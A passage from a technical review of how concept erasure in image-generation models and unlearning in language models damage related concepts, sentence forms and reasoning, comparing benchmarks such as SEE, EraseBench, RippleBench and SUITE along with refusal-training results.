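They tested four of the methods in SEE and Receler, which adds small trained "eraser" layers after each cross-attention layer. The table gives CLIP's accuracy on the related concepts, which the model should have kept:

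| Method | Similar objects | Similar artists | Binomial pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 85.0% | 69.0% | 88.5% |
| UCE | 82.7% | 61.0% | 86.1% |
| MACE | 66.4% | 49.2% | 70.7% |
| ESD | 65.9% | 40.3% | 70.6% |
| Receler | 65.4% | 22.8% | 57.5% |
| AdvUnlearn | 64.3% | 27.4% | 64.6% |

Every method except UCE reduced accuracy on similar objects by between a fifth and a quarter. Accuracy fell further for artists, by two-thirds with Receler, although CLIP recognized the artist in only 69 percent of the original pictures and may not measure style reliably. Objects that are often mentioned together, such as a lock and a key, lost about as much accuracy as similar objects, or more. A lock and a key look nothing alike, so appearing together in text may be enough for an edit to one concept to damage the other.

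The averages hide large differences between neighbors. When Receler erased "cat", accuracy on "tiger" fell from 100 to 27 percent and accuracy on "lynx" from 94 to 12 percent. When AdvUnlearn erased "cat", accuracy on "tiger" was 99 percent and accuracy on "lynx" fell to 74 percent.

A related concept can also stay recognizable but look worse. Amara and colleagues used a model trained on human feedback to score how free the pictures were of visible flaws. For the "cat" group, the score fell from 87.7 to 72.4 with UCE, slightly lower than with MACE or AdvUnlearn. They also showed 11 people 50 pairs of pictures of related concepts, each with one picture from the original model and one from the UCE-edited model. The participants preferred the original pictures for overall quality and saw fewer distortions in them, but were closer to neutral on which picture matched the text better. A separate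 group of nine people also preferred the original pictures to those from AdvUnlearn.

### How far the damage spreads

If edits mainly harm related concepts, damage should shrink as concepts become less related to the target. Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* with 25 concepts in five groups: dogs, vehicles, musical instruments, buildings and equipment. They generated 500 pictures of each concept and counted a picture as correct if the concept was among an image classifier's top five predictions. Erasing "English springer" sharply reduced accuracy on the other dog breeds and left nearly all the other concepts unaffected. Erasing one concept could also harm another more than the reverse.

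The two exceptions were the oboe and the bell cote (a small rooftop structure that holds a bell). Both lost accuracy whatever Bui and colleagues erased, including Taylor Swift and nudity. The unedited model drew these two correctly only about 60 percent of the time, compared with nearly 100 percent for the others. Stable Diffusion 1.4 is also poor at counting and placing objects before any edit, which may make these structural skills vulnerable too.

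EraseBench also reports that damage is local. In the examples with unrelated concepts, accuracy on "house" and "hot air balloon" stayed at 100 percent with every method. But these concepts are very easy, so moderate damage might not show up in them.

In SEE, by contrast, edits must also have done considerable damage outside the target's category. SEE's largest categories have ten objects, so a target has at most nine close relatives among the 78 other objects. If an edit had erased all nine and affected nothing else, average accuracy on the kept concepts would have fallen by about 11 points, but it fell by 25 to 39.

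UnlearnCanvas is a benchmark of art styles and objects. Dai and colleagues compile its results for Semantic Surgery and ten earlier methods, including weight edits. After an object was erased, eight of the ten earlier methods had lower accuracy on styles than on other objects, even though styles are hardly close in meaning to objects. EraseDiff scored 48 percent on styles and 94 percent on other objects. The comparison is rough, because their table gives no scores for the unedited model and styles may be harder to recognize.

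### Protecting the neighbors

Developers can try to limit damage to related concepts through the retain set or the anchor, which is the concept the edited model should generate in place of the target. Many methods use an empty prompt or a general word as the anchor.

Amara and colleagues added neighbors such as "tiger" and "panther" to the retain set one at a time while erasing "cat". Images of the neighbors improved, though they still looked worse than before the edit, and adding unrelated concepts such as "house" and "boat" didn't help. As the list of protected neighbors grew, the model gradually began generating cats again. Erasing "cat" together with its synonyms gave visually similar concepts a higher average score for freedom from flaws, 78.3 compared with 71.9 when only the main concept was erased.

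Redirecting a target to an anchor concept, such as Van Gogh to "Post-Impressionism", didn't consistently help in their tests. Bui and colleagues had better results with closer matches. Of the seven anchors they tried for each target, the best was a close relative that wasn't a synonym. Redirecting "English springer" to "Clumber spaniel" preserved other concepts better than redirecting it to an empty prompt. A synonym did even less damage but barely removed the target.

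Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SELECT*, repeated the comparison on ten targets, changing only the anchor. The figures below are percentage drops in a score for how strongly a concept appears in the pictures:

| Anchor | Example for "cat" | Target | Neighbors | Random concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym or near-synonym | house cat | 4.2 | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| Visually similar | tiger | 10.1 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
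| General or empty | animal | 12.9 | 2.6 | 0.3 |
| Same category, distinct | rabbit | 15.5 | 2.3 | 0.3 |
| Unrelated | chair | 25.3 | 4.5 | 0.4 |

With every anchor tested, neighbors lost six to ten times as much as random concepts. Zhang and colleagues conclude that unrelated anchors do the most damage, which is true in absolute terms, but these anchors also remove the most of the target. The ratio of neighbor damage to the drop in the target was 0.18 for unrelated anchors, 0.20 for general ones and 0.15 for distinct members of the same category.

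Their own method picks such an anchor automatically and puts other members of the category in the retain set. With SPEED, a recent closed-form method, they redirected "cat" to "dog". CLIP then detected no cats in the images generated for "cat", while accuracy on neighbors such as lions, tigers and wolves was 99.6 percent, down from 99.8 percent before the edit. Across nine targets, the erased object appeared 0.5 percent of the time and neighbors appeared 92.5 percent of the time.

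This result is hard to reconcile with EraseBench, where the erased cat reappeared. The likely reason is that this edit mapped "cat" to a specific concept, whereas Amara and colleagues normally used an empty anchor. The retain set may make the result look better than it is, since good scores on protected neighbors are weak evidence about neighbors left off the list. Still, the experiment shows that an edit can remove an object almost completely without destroying everything related to it.

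### Why UCE looks harmless in EraseBench

UCE lost less than 3 percent of its accuracy on similar objects in EraseBench and 27 percent of its accuracy on kept concepts in SEE. Comparing all four methods that appear in both benchmarks makes this look less like a peculiarity of UCE:

| Method | Relative loss in SEE | Relative loss in EraseBench |
|---|---|---|
| UCE | 27% | 3% |
| MACE | 40% | 22% |
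| AdvUnlearn | 40% | 24% |
| ESD | 42% | 22% |

UCE does the least damage on both benchmarks. For every method, damage is 16 to 25 points higher on SEE than on EraseBench, even though the EraseBench column covers only close neighbors and the SEE column covers everything the model should keep. The difference between UCE and the other methods therefore needs a separate explanation from the difference between the benchmarks.

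UCE did well largely because its erasure was weak. In the object tests of EraseBench, the target still appeared in 41.8 percent of UCE's pictures, compared with 8 to 25 percent for the other methods. When UCE was used to erase "seal", accuracy on "seal" rose from 53 to 74 percent, and accuracy on "walrus" also rose. When it successfully erased "goat", accuracy on "sheep" fell from 99 to 37 percent. Bui and colleagues used UCE to erase five of ten object classes at once. It removed all five completely, but accuracy on the other five fell from 97.6 to 49.5 percent, the worst result of the six methods they tested. In UnlearnCanvas, UCE removed 94 percent of its targets and again had the lowest accuracy on other objects, 39 percent.

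Weak erasure can't explain everything, because UCE sometimes removes a target cleanly. After it erased "ukulele", accuracy fell from 71 to 13 percent on that instrument, but only from 100 to 97 percent on "violin" and from 96 to 78 percent on "acoustic guitar".

The gap between the benchmarks may be partly due to the attributes in SEE's prompts. Of the 64 prompts for each object, 54 have two or three attributes. EraseBench also has long prompts, but they mostly add scenery, such as a rocky outcrop for the tiger. An edited model might be able to draw "a bus" but fail on "a small red metallic bus". If so, part of what SEE counts as the loss of related concepts would be trouble with combining attributes, which would support the claim about structural skills.

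Two of SEE's results count against this explanation. First, extra attributes tend to weaken an edit. For example, "red bird" still produced birds after "bird" was erased. Second, edits damaged kept prompts less when their edit distance from the target was greater, and if the target is a bare noun, adding attributes to a kept prompt increases that distance.

Attributes in the targets are a more promising explanation. Saha and colleagues also erased concepts such as "blue couch", after which the models could no longer draw a blue chair. After "green broccoli" was erased, they could no longer draw a green handbag. Each color word appears in a quarter of all SEE prompts, so an edit that weakens "blue" could damage images of many things besides couches. Weakened color words would account for both the size and the spread of the losses in SEE, whereas EraseBench mostly erases plain nouns and artists'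 names. But the damage would then be to a shared word, which is neither a semantic neighbor in the usual sense nor a structural skill. Saha and colleagues could test this explanation by separating targets with attributes from those without and counting how many failed prompts share a word with the target.

### Neighbors and binding in the same edited models

SEE measures both kept concepts and attribute leakage for the same six methods, which allows the comparison needed to test the strong form of the claim. On both measures, UCE does the least damage, followed by RECE, MACE, AdvUnlearn, ESD and SPM. Nothing in these results suggests that an edit spares concepts but damages binding.

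The two kinds of damage are also similar in size. Accuracy on kept concepts fell by 27 to 42 percent of its starting value. Leakage started at 35 percent and rose by 26 to 40 percent of the remaining 65 points. The accuracy figures are averages over near and distant concepts, and the nearest ones did worse. "Wine glass", for example, lost about half its accuracy. The leakage figures come from prompts that name the erased object, where binding errors are most likely, yet binding was damaged no more than the neighboring concepts were.

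For binding, the evidence from erased objects goes against the strong form. Counting and position remain open because SEE and EraseBench include no prompts such as "three spoons" or "a spoon to the left of a bowl". This gap is serious because 2D position had the largest median drop on T2I-CompBench++ after nudity removal. A researcher could fill it by erasing "cup" and testing the same model on wine glasses, groups of three dogs, and a dog to the left of a chair, scoring position only when both objects appear.

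## Damage by topic and by question form in language models

Unlearning studies of language models compare damage to the model's answers to questions on nearby topics with damage to its answers to questions that share only the grammar of the removed ones. These studies mostly test recall of facts, so they have no direct counterpart to the green banana and brown dog examples.

### Damage by distance from the topic

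Rinberg and colleagues built their benchmark, RippleBench, from WMDP-Bio, a set of 1,273 multiple-choice questions on knowledge relevant to biological weapons. They used a language model to reduce the questions to 584 topics, and search software to rank the 1,000 Wikipedia articles closest to each topic. The language model then wrote five questions per article, producing 352,961 distinct questions. For the topic "influenza B virus", the first ten articles include other flu viruses, ranks 50 to 100 include rhinoviruses, and ranks 250 to 500 include herd immunity. Articles beyond rank 500, such as one on the database software Berkeley DB, are unrelated to the topic.

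The ripple function gives the average loss at each distance from the target:

R(x) = average of [ U(θ, c′) − U(θ′, c′) ] over all concepts c′ at distance x

Here θ is the original model, θ′ is the edited one, and U is the share of questions about c′ that a model answers correctly. If R(50) were 0.10, the edit would have lowered the model's accuracy on articles at rank 50 by ten percentage points.

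The group tested eight unlearning methods on Llama 3 8B, an open-weight model from Meta. With all eight, accuracy fell most near the target topic and less further away. With ELM, which trains the model to imitate one without knowledge of the topic, accuracy recovered smoothly with distance. With GradDiff and TAR, accuracy losses stayed steep at every distance. GradDiff trains the model to do badly on the forget set and well on the retain set, while TAR also simulates an attacker who tries to restore the knowledge.

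Rinberg and colleagues repeated part of the test on Mistral-7B, Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B. The curves for each method were nearly identical across models, so they concluded that the pattern of damage depends on the method rather than the model. They based this on ELM, which they ran on all four models, including Llama, and RMU, which they ran on two. They tested GradDiff and TAR only on Llama, so the persistent losses might not recur on other models.

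The fading doesn't seem to come from distant questions being easier. Paid online workers were about equally accurate at every distance, scoring 71 to 76 percent when they could see the relevant facts and 46 to 48 percent when they couldn't.

The correct answer is B or C 82 percent of the time, which could affect the curves. A badly damaged model that always answered A would score 10 percent, and one that always answered C would score 44 percent. Rinberg and colleagues argue that this imbalance can't distort the measured losses because both models answer the same questions, but that is true only if the edit doesn't change which letters the model tends to choose.

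Losses on unrelated articles can't come from closeness to anthrax or flu. They could reflect general damage, or damage to answering multiple-choice questions in particular. RippleBench can't separate these two explanations because all its questions are multiple-choice.

With most methods, accuracy fell much further on the original WMDP questions than on RippleBench questions about the nearest topics. Rinberg and colleagues suggest this is because the methods suppress particular phrasings more than the underlying knowledge. But the two sets of questions have different authors and cover different facts, so phrasing may not account for the whole gap.

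### Questions with the same form

Chang and Lee tested the effect of form directly. Their syntactically similar neighbor set contains questions that follow a pattern found in the forget set, such as "When was X born?", but ask about people or things outside it. Once they have blanked out names, dates and titles, the similarity of two questions is:

similarity = 1 − (character changes needed) / (length of the longer question)

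Two questions count as having the same form if their similarity is 0.75 or above, and different forms if it is 0.4 or below. The measure reflects spelling more than grammar. For example, "When was X born?" and "Where was X born?" differ by two character changes, and the longer has 17 characters, so their similarity is 0.88, although the answer to one is a date and the answer to the other is a place.

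The forget set had 150 questions about ten famous people. Chang and Lee compared the same-form questions with two sets of topic neighbors, whose questions all had to differ in form from the forget set. If J. K. Rowling is the target, Emma Watson is a linked person, Mark Twain shares her profession, and Nelson Mandela can appear in a same-form question. They applied four methods to Llama 3 8B and adjusted each until it forgot about the same amount:

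- Gradient ascent (GA) trains the model to do badly on the forget set.
- NPO is a gentler version of GA.
- IDK trains the model to reply "I don't know".
- DPO trains it to prefer such a reply to the true answer.

The score is an average of four measures, including the probability of the right answer and the overlap in wording with it. These are the relative drops, calculated from the paper's scores:

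| Method | Linked people | Same profession | Same form |
|---|---|---|---|
| GA | 42% | 43% | 51% |
| NPO | 43% | 43% | 52% |
| IDK | 72% | 74% | 77% |
| DPO | 76% | 70% | 82% |

Scores fell most on same-form questions with every method, but they also fell substantially on the topic neighbors. Part of the difference comes from the starting scores, which were 0.77 for the same-form set and 0.71 and 0.73 for the others. If GA had brought all three sets down to the same final score, the same-form set would still have dropped by about 46 percent. With IDK and DPO, some of the loss is probably refusal. A model that has learned to answer "I don't know" when asked for Rowling's birthday may give the same answer for Mandela's while still retaining the date.

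Chang and Lee report the same pattern on TOFU, a benchmark of invented authors, but the scores in their appendix show otherwise. With GA, scores fell by 42 percent on same-profession questions and by 35 percent on same-form questions. With DPO, they fell by 55 and 42 percent, and with NPO they fell equally on both sets. Either the column headings are swapped or the effect didn't appear on TOFU. Each set had only 34 questions.

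The same-form questions were also divided by subject. If damage depended on topic, it should have been worst for people, because the forget set was about people. But GA lowered scores by about 80 percent for companies, products, creative works and fictional characters, compared with 51 percent for people. This would be strong evidence that damage depends more on question form than on topic, but the appendix gives GA and NPO identical scores in all four nonhuman categories. That looks like a copying error, and the result needs repeating.

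Rewording the questions did not remove the damage, which suggests that their exact wording did not cause it. Chang and Lee wrote three paraphrases of each question, and the same-form set still had the larger relative drop with GA, 56 percent against 49 percent. However, the final scores were almost equal (0.310 and 0.313), so the difference in the drops comes from the same-form set's higher starting score. Rewording also leaves the kind of fact unchanged. A reworded question about Mandela's birthday is still about a birthday, and the edit may have damaged recall of birthdays in general.

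The gradient experiment used gradient ascent on one group of same-form questions and tracked the size of the gradient (the change in weights that a training step would call for) on other questions. The gradient grew faster for questions of the same form. Gradients tend to grow as a model gets worse at a question, so this may be the same loss measured another way. Gradient size also doesn't show the gradient's direction, which determines whether forgetting one fact weakens another.

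### Both kinds of question in the same models

RippleBench varies the topic and keeps the format fixed, while Chang and Lee mostly compare form with moderately close topics. SUITE, the benchmark by Peleg and colleagues, includes both kinds of question and a much closer topic. In this test the target was the Challenger disaster and the model was Llama 3.2 3B. The table gives the percentage of correct answers:

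| Method | Same form | Shared word | Closest topic | Near topics | Distant topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 36 | 70 | 44 | 36.0 | 47.6 |
| GradDiff | 6 | 42 | 0 | 13.6 | 18.8 |
| JensUn | 24 | 64 | 0 | 36.0 | 43.2 |
| NPO | 26 | 58 | 16 | 20.8 | 38.0 |
| PDU | 20 | 64 | 12 | 24.0 | 34.0 |
| RMU | 34 | 56 | 0 | 37.6 | 44.8 |
| JensUn++ | 36 | 70 | 0 | 32.0 | 43.2 |

The benchmark has 16 tiers of topics. The closest tier covers the space shuttle Challenger apart from the disaster, for example in a question about the year of its first flight. The next five tiers are near topics, and the last ten are distant topics.

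With every method, accuracy fell more on the closest topic than on same-form questions, in both absolute and relative terms. GradDiff lowered same-form accuracy from 36 to 6 percent and accuracy on the closest topic from 44 percent to zero. JensUn++, the group's own method, did not lower same-form accuracy but also scored zero on the closest topic. It trains the model to refuse questions about the disaster, so some of the failures on that topic may be refusals to discuss the shuttle at all.

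The near topics had an advantage in this test because the models trained on other questions about them as a retain set. The retain set did not cover the remaining columns. Across the six methods, the median relative drop was 100 percent for the closest topic, 31 percent for same-form questions, 15 percent for distant topics and 13 percent for questions that shared only a word.

This order largely reconciles the studies. Mark Twain is much less closely related to J. K. Rowling than the shuttle is to its own accident, so Chang and Lee were comparing same-form questions with neighbors at a middle distance. Form can matter more than topic at that distance, but topic matters more right next to the target, as the steep start of the RippleBench curves would suggest. But SUITE's numbers come from one target and one small model, and the scores for the closest topic are consistent with a set of only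 25 questions, 11 of which the original model answered correctly.

### What a retain set protects

Scores on the retain set can hide this damage. In the same experiment, NPO raised accuracy on the retain questions, which the model was trained on, from 27.7 to 76.5 percent, but accuracy on other questions about the same topics fell from 36 to 20.8 percent.

Peleg and colleagues then used a broader retain set that included the closest topic, questions of the same form and questions with shared words. With GradDiff, average accuracy on the knowledge the model should keep rose from 23.8 to 45.2 percent, compared with 51.1 percent for the original model. Accuracy also rose with four of the other five methods. With the fifth, NPO, it fell by a point, but NPO removed far more of the target knowledge than before.

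Even so, accuracy remained lowest on the closest topics. When the group unlearned four subjects in turn with this kind of retain set, GradDiff's accuracy on the closest topics fell from 44 to 17.3 percent. On the five most distant tiers, which were never in the retain set, it fell only from 57.2 to 47 percent.

Chang and Lee compared retain sets made from each of their three kinds of neighbor. The next table averages the final scores over their four methods, with ordinary training on the retain set:

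| Retain set | Linked people | Same profession | Same form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Linked people | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| Same profession | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| Same form | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.41 |

A retain set of same-form questions protected other same-form questions best, and it protected the remaining questions about as well as a retain set of topic neighbors did. Surprisingly, it protected same-profession questions better than a same-profession retain set did. When Chang and Lee instead penalized the model for departing from its original predictions, the same-form retain set gave the best average in all three columns. None of these retain sets came close to preventing the damage.

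How much of the retain set the model sees also matters. *Standard vs. Modular Sampling* criticizes the common practice of pairing each forget question with one retain question per pass through the data. With that study's 98 forget questions, 1,801 retain questions and four passes, the model would see at most 392 retain questions, or 22 percent. The paper recommends mixing linked and similar people in the retain set and pairing each target with its own neighbors.

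### Failures triggered by a word

One of SUITE's shared-word questions asks which letter in "Challenger" repeats first. The answer is L, and the original model got it right. After unlearning with the narrow retain set, only JensUn++'s model still did. GradDiff's model answered S, NPO's answered C, and PDU's answered E, which also repeats, but later than L. RMU's model wrote "Answer" over and over.

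The failure on this question is tied to one word, although the question does require a small structural skill, comparing letters and keeping track of their order. Peleg and colleagues found that RMU's model broke down whenever the text contained "Challenger" with a capital C, but not when it contained "challenger" in lowercase. RMU pushes the model's internal vectors in a random direction on text from the forget set, so a word found only in that set can trigger the disruption. Asking the same question about "butterfly" would test whether the model can still compare letters.

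Text from the removed topic can also cause a model to answer an unrelated question incorrectly. In *RA²*, Ling, Xiao and colleagues (2026) placed a WMDP question before a harmless question from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, and scored only the harmless one. The model edited with RMU scored 56.4 percent on MMLU alone and 29.4 percent with the WMDP question in front. After correcting for guessing, its score fell by 86 percent.

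An irrelevant question might distract any model, but distraction probably explains no more than half of RMU's loss. The group's own unlearning method, which moves the vectors toward those of ordinary text instead of in a random direction, scored 56.6 and 43 percent on the same two tests. In one of the group's examples, RMU's model correctly named chlorophyll as the pigment that makes plants green, but replied "This is a saaaa" when the question followed a preface about biosecurity. These tests don't show whether the added text disrupts the model's attention to the other words in the prompt or something later in the computation.

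Trigger words resemble the weakened color words that may explain some of the damage to image models after the removal of "blue couch".

### Why unlearning Paris affects Madrid

Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, calculated the change in weights that would make Llama 3.2 1B less likely to complete "The capital of France is" with "Paris", and the change that would make it less likely to complete "The capital of Spain is" with "Madrid". The cosine similarity of the two changes was 0.84, and they describe unlearning the French fact as also unlearning the Spanish one, 84 percent as strongly.

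The overlap follows from how training updates a layer. For a single word position, the change to a weight matrix is the product of two vectors. One is the activation vector *a*, which the layer receives as input. The other is the gradient vector *g*, which describes how the layer's output should change. For two facts, this gives

cos(change 1, change 2) = cos(a₁, a₂) × cos(g₁, g₂)

For example, if the activations had a similarity of 0.95 and the gradients 0.88, the changes would have a similarity of 0.84. Both similarities are high because most of what the model represents just before the answer has little to do with France. It represents that the text is in English, that the sentence is about a capital and that a city name should come next. Training can make "Paris" less likely by weakening any of these, and the model also needs them to produce "Madrid".

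The 84 percent is not a loss of accuracy. A small step against "Paris" lowers the log-probability of "Madrid" by

0.84 × (size of Madrid's gradient) / (size of Paris's gradient)

times as much as it lowers that of "Paris". The effect is 84 percent as strong only if the two gradients are the same size. Even then, "Madrid" could remain the most likely answer. Sondej and Yang didn't count how many capitals the model got wrong after actually forgetting Paris.

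France and Spain share a kind of topic as well as a sentence form, so this pair alone can't separate the two. The other comparisons help a little:

| Fact | Similarity to the Paris change |
|---|---|
| Capital of Spain, in English | 84% |
| Capital of France, in German | 54% |
| Capital of France, in Spanish | 48% |
| Capital of France, in Russian | 16% |
| Capital of France, in Portuguese | 4% |
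| Salt contains sodium | 10% |
| Diamond contains carbon | 8% |

The English sentence about Spain overlapped more than any of the translations of the fact about France, so wording matters a great deal. But it isn't the only factor, since the overlap was only 37 and 19 percent for the fictional capitals Solitude and Edoras. A small model may know these places less well, and Sondej and Yang found that false statements overlapped little or not at all.

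The finding led to a more selective method. It identifies the directions that vary most across the forget set's activations and gradients, treats them as general, and removes them before calculating each update. On hazardous biology questions, this method made the facts much harder to restore than older methods did. It raised the model's loss on ordinary text by only about 0.1 percent, while the older methods were allowed to raise it by up to 3 percent. Much of the spillover therefore seems avoidable, at least for narrow sets of facts.

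### Sentence form and structural skills

Same-form questions test recall, not the ability to combine parts. They share wording with the forget set, require the same kind of answer, and often ask for the same kind of fact. An edit that suppresses any of these can cause a wrong answer or a refusal. If the edit had damaged a structural skill, the model should also fail on sentences with different wording and subjects.

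SUITE shows little sign of broader damage. On general-knowledge questions, such as the year of Julius Caesar's assassination, the original model scored 86 percent and five of the six edited models scored between 84 and 88 percent. Those questions also require the model to work out who did what and what is being asked. The model edited with GradDiff scored 64 percent, so its losses on questions of the same form probably include some broader damage.

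General-knowledge questions still mainly test memory. A direct test of structural skills would put all the facts in the prompt, such as the birth years of three invented people, and ask which person is the oldest. A model could then fail only by mishandling those facts. None of these studies includes such a test, although reasoning scores after unlearning come closer.

The results for topics are easier to interpret. They contradict the part of the claim about semantic neighbors being largely unharmed, since performance on the closest topics fell sharply in SUITE and RippleBench. The results for same-form questions do not test the other part of the claim.

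### Relearning through sentence form

A later paper, *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026), suggests why the form of a question matters. It examines how unlearned models recover removed facts after further training on harmless data. The researchers made a model forget ten of TOFU's invented authors, then tried to restore the authors' full names using two sets of training data. One set contained other facts about the same authors, and the other contained questions about the full names of different authors.

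Training on name questions about other people restored more of the forgotten names than training on other facts about the forgotten authors, with all three unlearning methods tested. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, training on the other facts restored none of the names, while training on the name questions restored them after a few updates.

Yoon and colleagues traced this to the words around each name. The model's answers began with a stock phrase such as "The full name of the author is", followed by the name. During unlearning, the probability of the stock phrase fell faster than that of the name. Training the model on the phrase with other authors made the phrase likely again, and the model then produced the forgotten name too. The same mechanism could explain the collateral damage to same-form questions, because an edit that suppresses a stock phrase would interfere with every answer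 that begins with it.

Some of Yoon and colleagues' evidence is weaker than the rest. An earlier benchmark had found that data on the removed topic restores the most, but most of that advantage disappeared when they reran it with equal amounts of training. They attribute the recovery to sentence form. In the Harry Potter test, however, placeholder Latin ("Lorem ipsum") restored about as much as passages about Harry Potter. On their character-based measure, the Latin had a similarity of 0.18 to the forgotten questions, and the passages had 0.19. Scores that low probably reflect little more than the letters that any two texts share. A simpler explanation is that almost any further training can bring back some of the facts.

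The experiment with reworded questions is more convincing. Yoon and colleagues used GPT-4o to rewrite the forget set so that its questions varied in form. Unlearning then suppressed the names about as much as the surrounding words, and the names stayed forgotten after 50 steps of unlearning. Collateral damage also fell. The average score on the other invented authors rose from 0.16 with the original forget set to 0.31, and the score on real authors rose from 0.40 to 0.49. Scores on general facts barely changed. The group attributes the gain to speed, since the model forgot the names in fewer steps with varied questions and so had less time to lose other knowledge.

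## Reasoning after unlearning and refusal training

Multi-step reasoning is the closest skill to binding or counting that researchers routinely measure in language models. To solve a competition math problem, a model has to keep several quantities apart and use each in the right place, much as an image model asked for a green banana has to apply the green to the banana and not to another object. The resemblance is loose because the math problem also requires recalled facts, arithmetic and often thousands of words of working. An edited model can therefore fail because it stopped writing out its working or declined to answer, even if it can still combine parts as well as before.

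Most of the studies below use the same three tests. AIME 2024 has 30 hard problems from a US high school competition, so each is worth 3.3 percentage points. MATH-500 has 500 competition problems, most of them easier. GPQA has difficult science questions with four options each. Guessing should score about 25 percent, so a model that scores well below that is often giving no usable answer.

### Unlearning in reasoning models

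A reasoning model writes a long passage of working, called a reasoning trace, before its final answer. Wang, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model Unlearning*, applied RMU to two DeepSeek reasoning models with 8 billion and 14 billion weights. RMU lowered their accuracy on WMDP's questions about hazardous knowledge from 62 and 76 percent to about 31 percent. But a fifth of the smaller model's traces still contained relevant information, so the group extended RMU to the traces. Their final method, R²MU, also keeps the model's internal vectors on worked math solutions close to their original values.

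| Model | Method | Average of three reasoning tests | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | Original | 52.7% | 53.0% |
| 8B | RMU | 49.5% | 46.0% |
| 8B | RMU on traces too | 0% | 45.6% |
| 8B | R²MU | 52.6% | 46.4% |
| 14B | Original | 65.7% | 73.4% |
| 14B | RMU | 48.9% | 68.2% |
| 14B | RMU on traces too | 16.9% | 68.2% |
| 14B | R²MU | 63.0% | 68.4% |

With plain RMU, the larger model lost 26 percent of its reasoning score and 7 percent of its MMLU score. With the same method and forget set, the smaller model lost more on MMLU (13 percent) than on reasoning (6 percent). MMLU is also a poor test of damage to related concepts, since it mixes virology with law and history.

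In the third row, reasoning fell to zero while MMLU hardly moved from its level under plain RMU. This is not clear evidence of a lost skill with intact knowledge, because the zero includes GPQA, so the model must have stopped producing answers that the software could score. This version of the edit scrambles the model's vectors on reasoning traces about the forget set, and the disruption probably spread to traces on every subject. MMLU scores may have held up because a model can pick an option on that test without writing a trace. NPO also brought the larger model to zero on all three reasoning tests, including GPQA.

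R²MU restored nearly all the reasoning ability. When Wang and colleagues raised the weight of the protective term from 0.25 to 1, the smaller model's MATH-500 score rose from 40 to 84.2 percent. Two of the three reasoning tests are math tests, which resemble the protected data, but scores on the third, GPQA, also recovered. MMLU scores did not recover, so the remaining damage was mostly lost knowledge.

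One of the group's failed variants penalized words such as "wait" and "but", which these models use when they begin to recheck their work. Both models scored about six points lower on MATH-500 with this penalty than with plain RMU. An edit can therefore lower a reasoning score by discouraging the habit of rechecking.

### Models that also take images

*Towards Reasoning-Preserving Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark of pictures and profiles of people, some of whom the model has to forget. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judges three times whether the steps in each reasoning trace are valid and supported by the evidence, and the majority verdict is used.

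Every method that changed the model's weights lowered this reasoning score on every split of the benchmark, including those covering people the model should still know about and a separate set of celebrities. Some of the drop may come from lost knowledge, because a reasoning trace that states a wrong fact about someone also fails the check.

R²MU protected reasoning well in text models but severely damaged it here. The edited models often repeated "wait" or "thinking" without making progress. In Qwen-2.5-VL, one of the two models tested, accuracy on classification questions fell only from 54.1 to 52.8 percent for the people to keep and from 60.8 to 60 percent for celebrities. Of the language model results, this comes closest to an edit that spares related knowledge but harms a structural skill. It is weak support for the strong form of the claim, because accuracy on the people to forget fell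 only from 60.7 to 57 percent, so the edit had removed little, and because a model stuck on "wait" has a more basic problem than putting parts together wrongly. The worked math solutions that protect reasoning in R²MU's text models may be too different from reasoning about a picture to protect it.

The group's own method, R-MUSE, shifts the model's vectors while it answers instead of changing its weights. To find what to protect, R-MUSE compares the vectors for step-by-step solutions with those for direct answers to the same questions. The directions in which the two sets differ most form a "reasoning retain subspace", and R-MUSE removes any part of its shift that lies in that subspace. It preserved more of the model's reasoning than the weight-changing methods, and turning the protection off lowered the reasoning score noticeably.

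However, that comparison doesn't isolate the subspace's role in protecting reasoning, because R-MUSE also uses the subspace to decide which questions to leave alone, and Li and colleagues switched off both functions together. Without them, the method shifted the vectors on every question, and classification accuracy for the people whose information the model was meant to keep fell from 54 to 34 percent. The subspace may protect reasoning mainly by keeping the edit away from unrelated questions, in which case the comparison provides little evidence about where reasoning is located in the model.

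### The safety tax

Researchers who study refusal training call this kind of loss a "safety tax". *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) traces it to the older "alignment tax", a decline in translation, reading comprehension and question answering after training on human feedback. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) looked for this loss in reasoning models.

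The starting model, s1.1-32B, had become better at reasoning but more willing to answer harmful questions. It was then trained for five passes on 1,000 harmful questions, using one of two datasets. In DirectRefusal, every reasoning trace is the single line "I should not answer this question!", followed by a refusal. In SafeChain, the traces are long and discuss the particular request.

| Stage | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH-500 | Harmful answers |
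|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 16.7% | 40.4% | 65.2% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 40.0% | 58.6% | 91.6% | 60.4% |
| Then DirectRefusal | 13.3% | 35.4% | 48.8% | 0.8% |
| Then SafeChain | 30.0% | 51.5% | 87.4% | 30.8% |

DirectRefusal cut the average reasoning score from 63.4 to 32.5 percent, lower than before reasoning training. SafeChain cut it only to 56.3 percent, but the model still gave harmful answers to almost a third of the harmful questions.

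The DirectRefusal result may reflect a habit of short reasoning rather than a loss of ability. The model was trained on the same one-line thought 5,000 times over five passes, and may have carried the habit over to math, where long working helps a great deal. Some of its errors could also be refusals. Huang and colleagues report accuracy, which does not distinguish refusals from wrong or hasty solutions. Forcing the edited model to write a longer trace and counting refusals separately would show how much ability it had lost.

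Results on the other models suggest that the style of the training text matters. SafeChain's traces came from a DeepSeek model. On DeepSeek's 32B reasoning model, SafeChain lowered the GPQA score only from 55.6 to 54.6 percent, or about two questions. On LIMO-32B, which learned to reason from different data, it lowered the score from 49.5 to 41.4 percent, and harmful answers rose by a point. The DeepSeek model's harmful answers fell by less than nine points, so its small GPQA loss may be partly because the edit was mild.

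### Small updates to the weights

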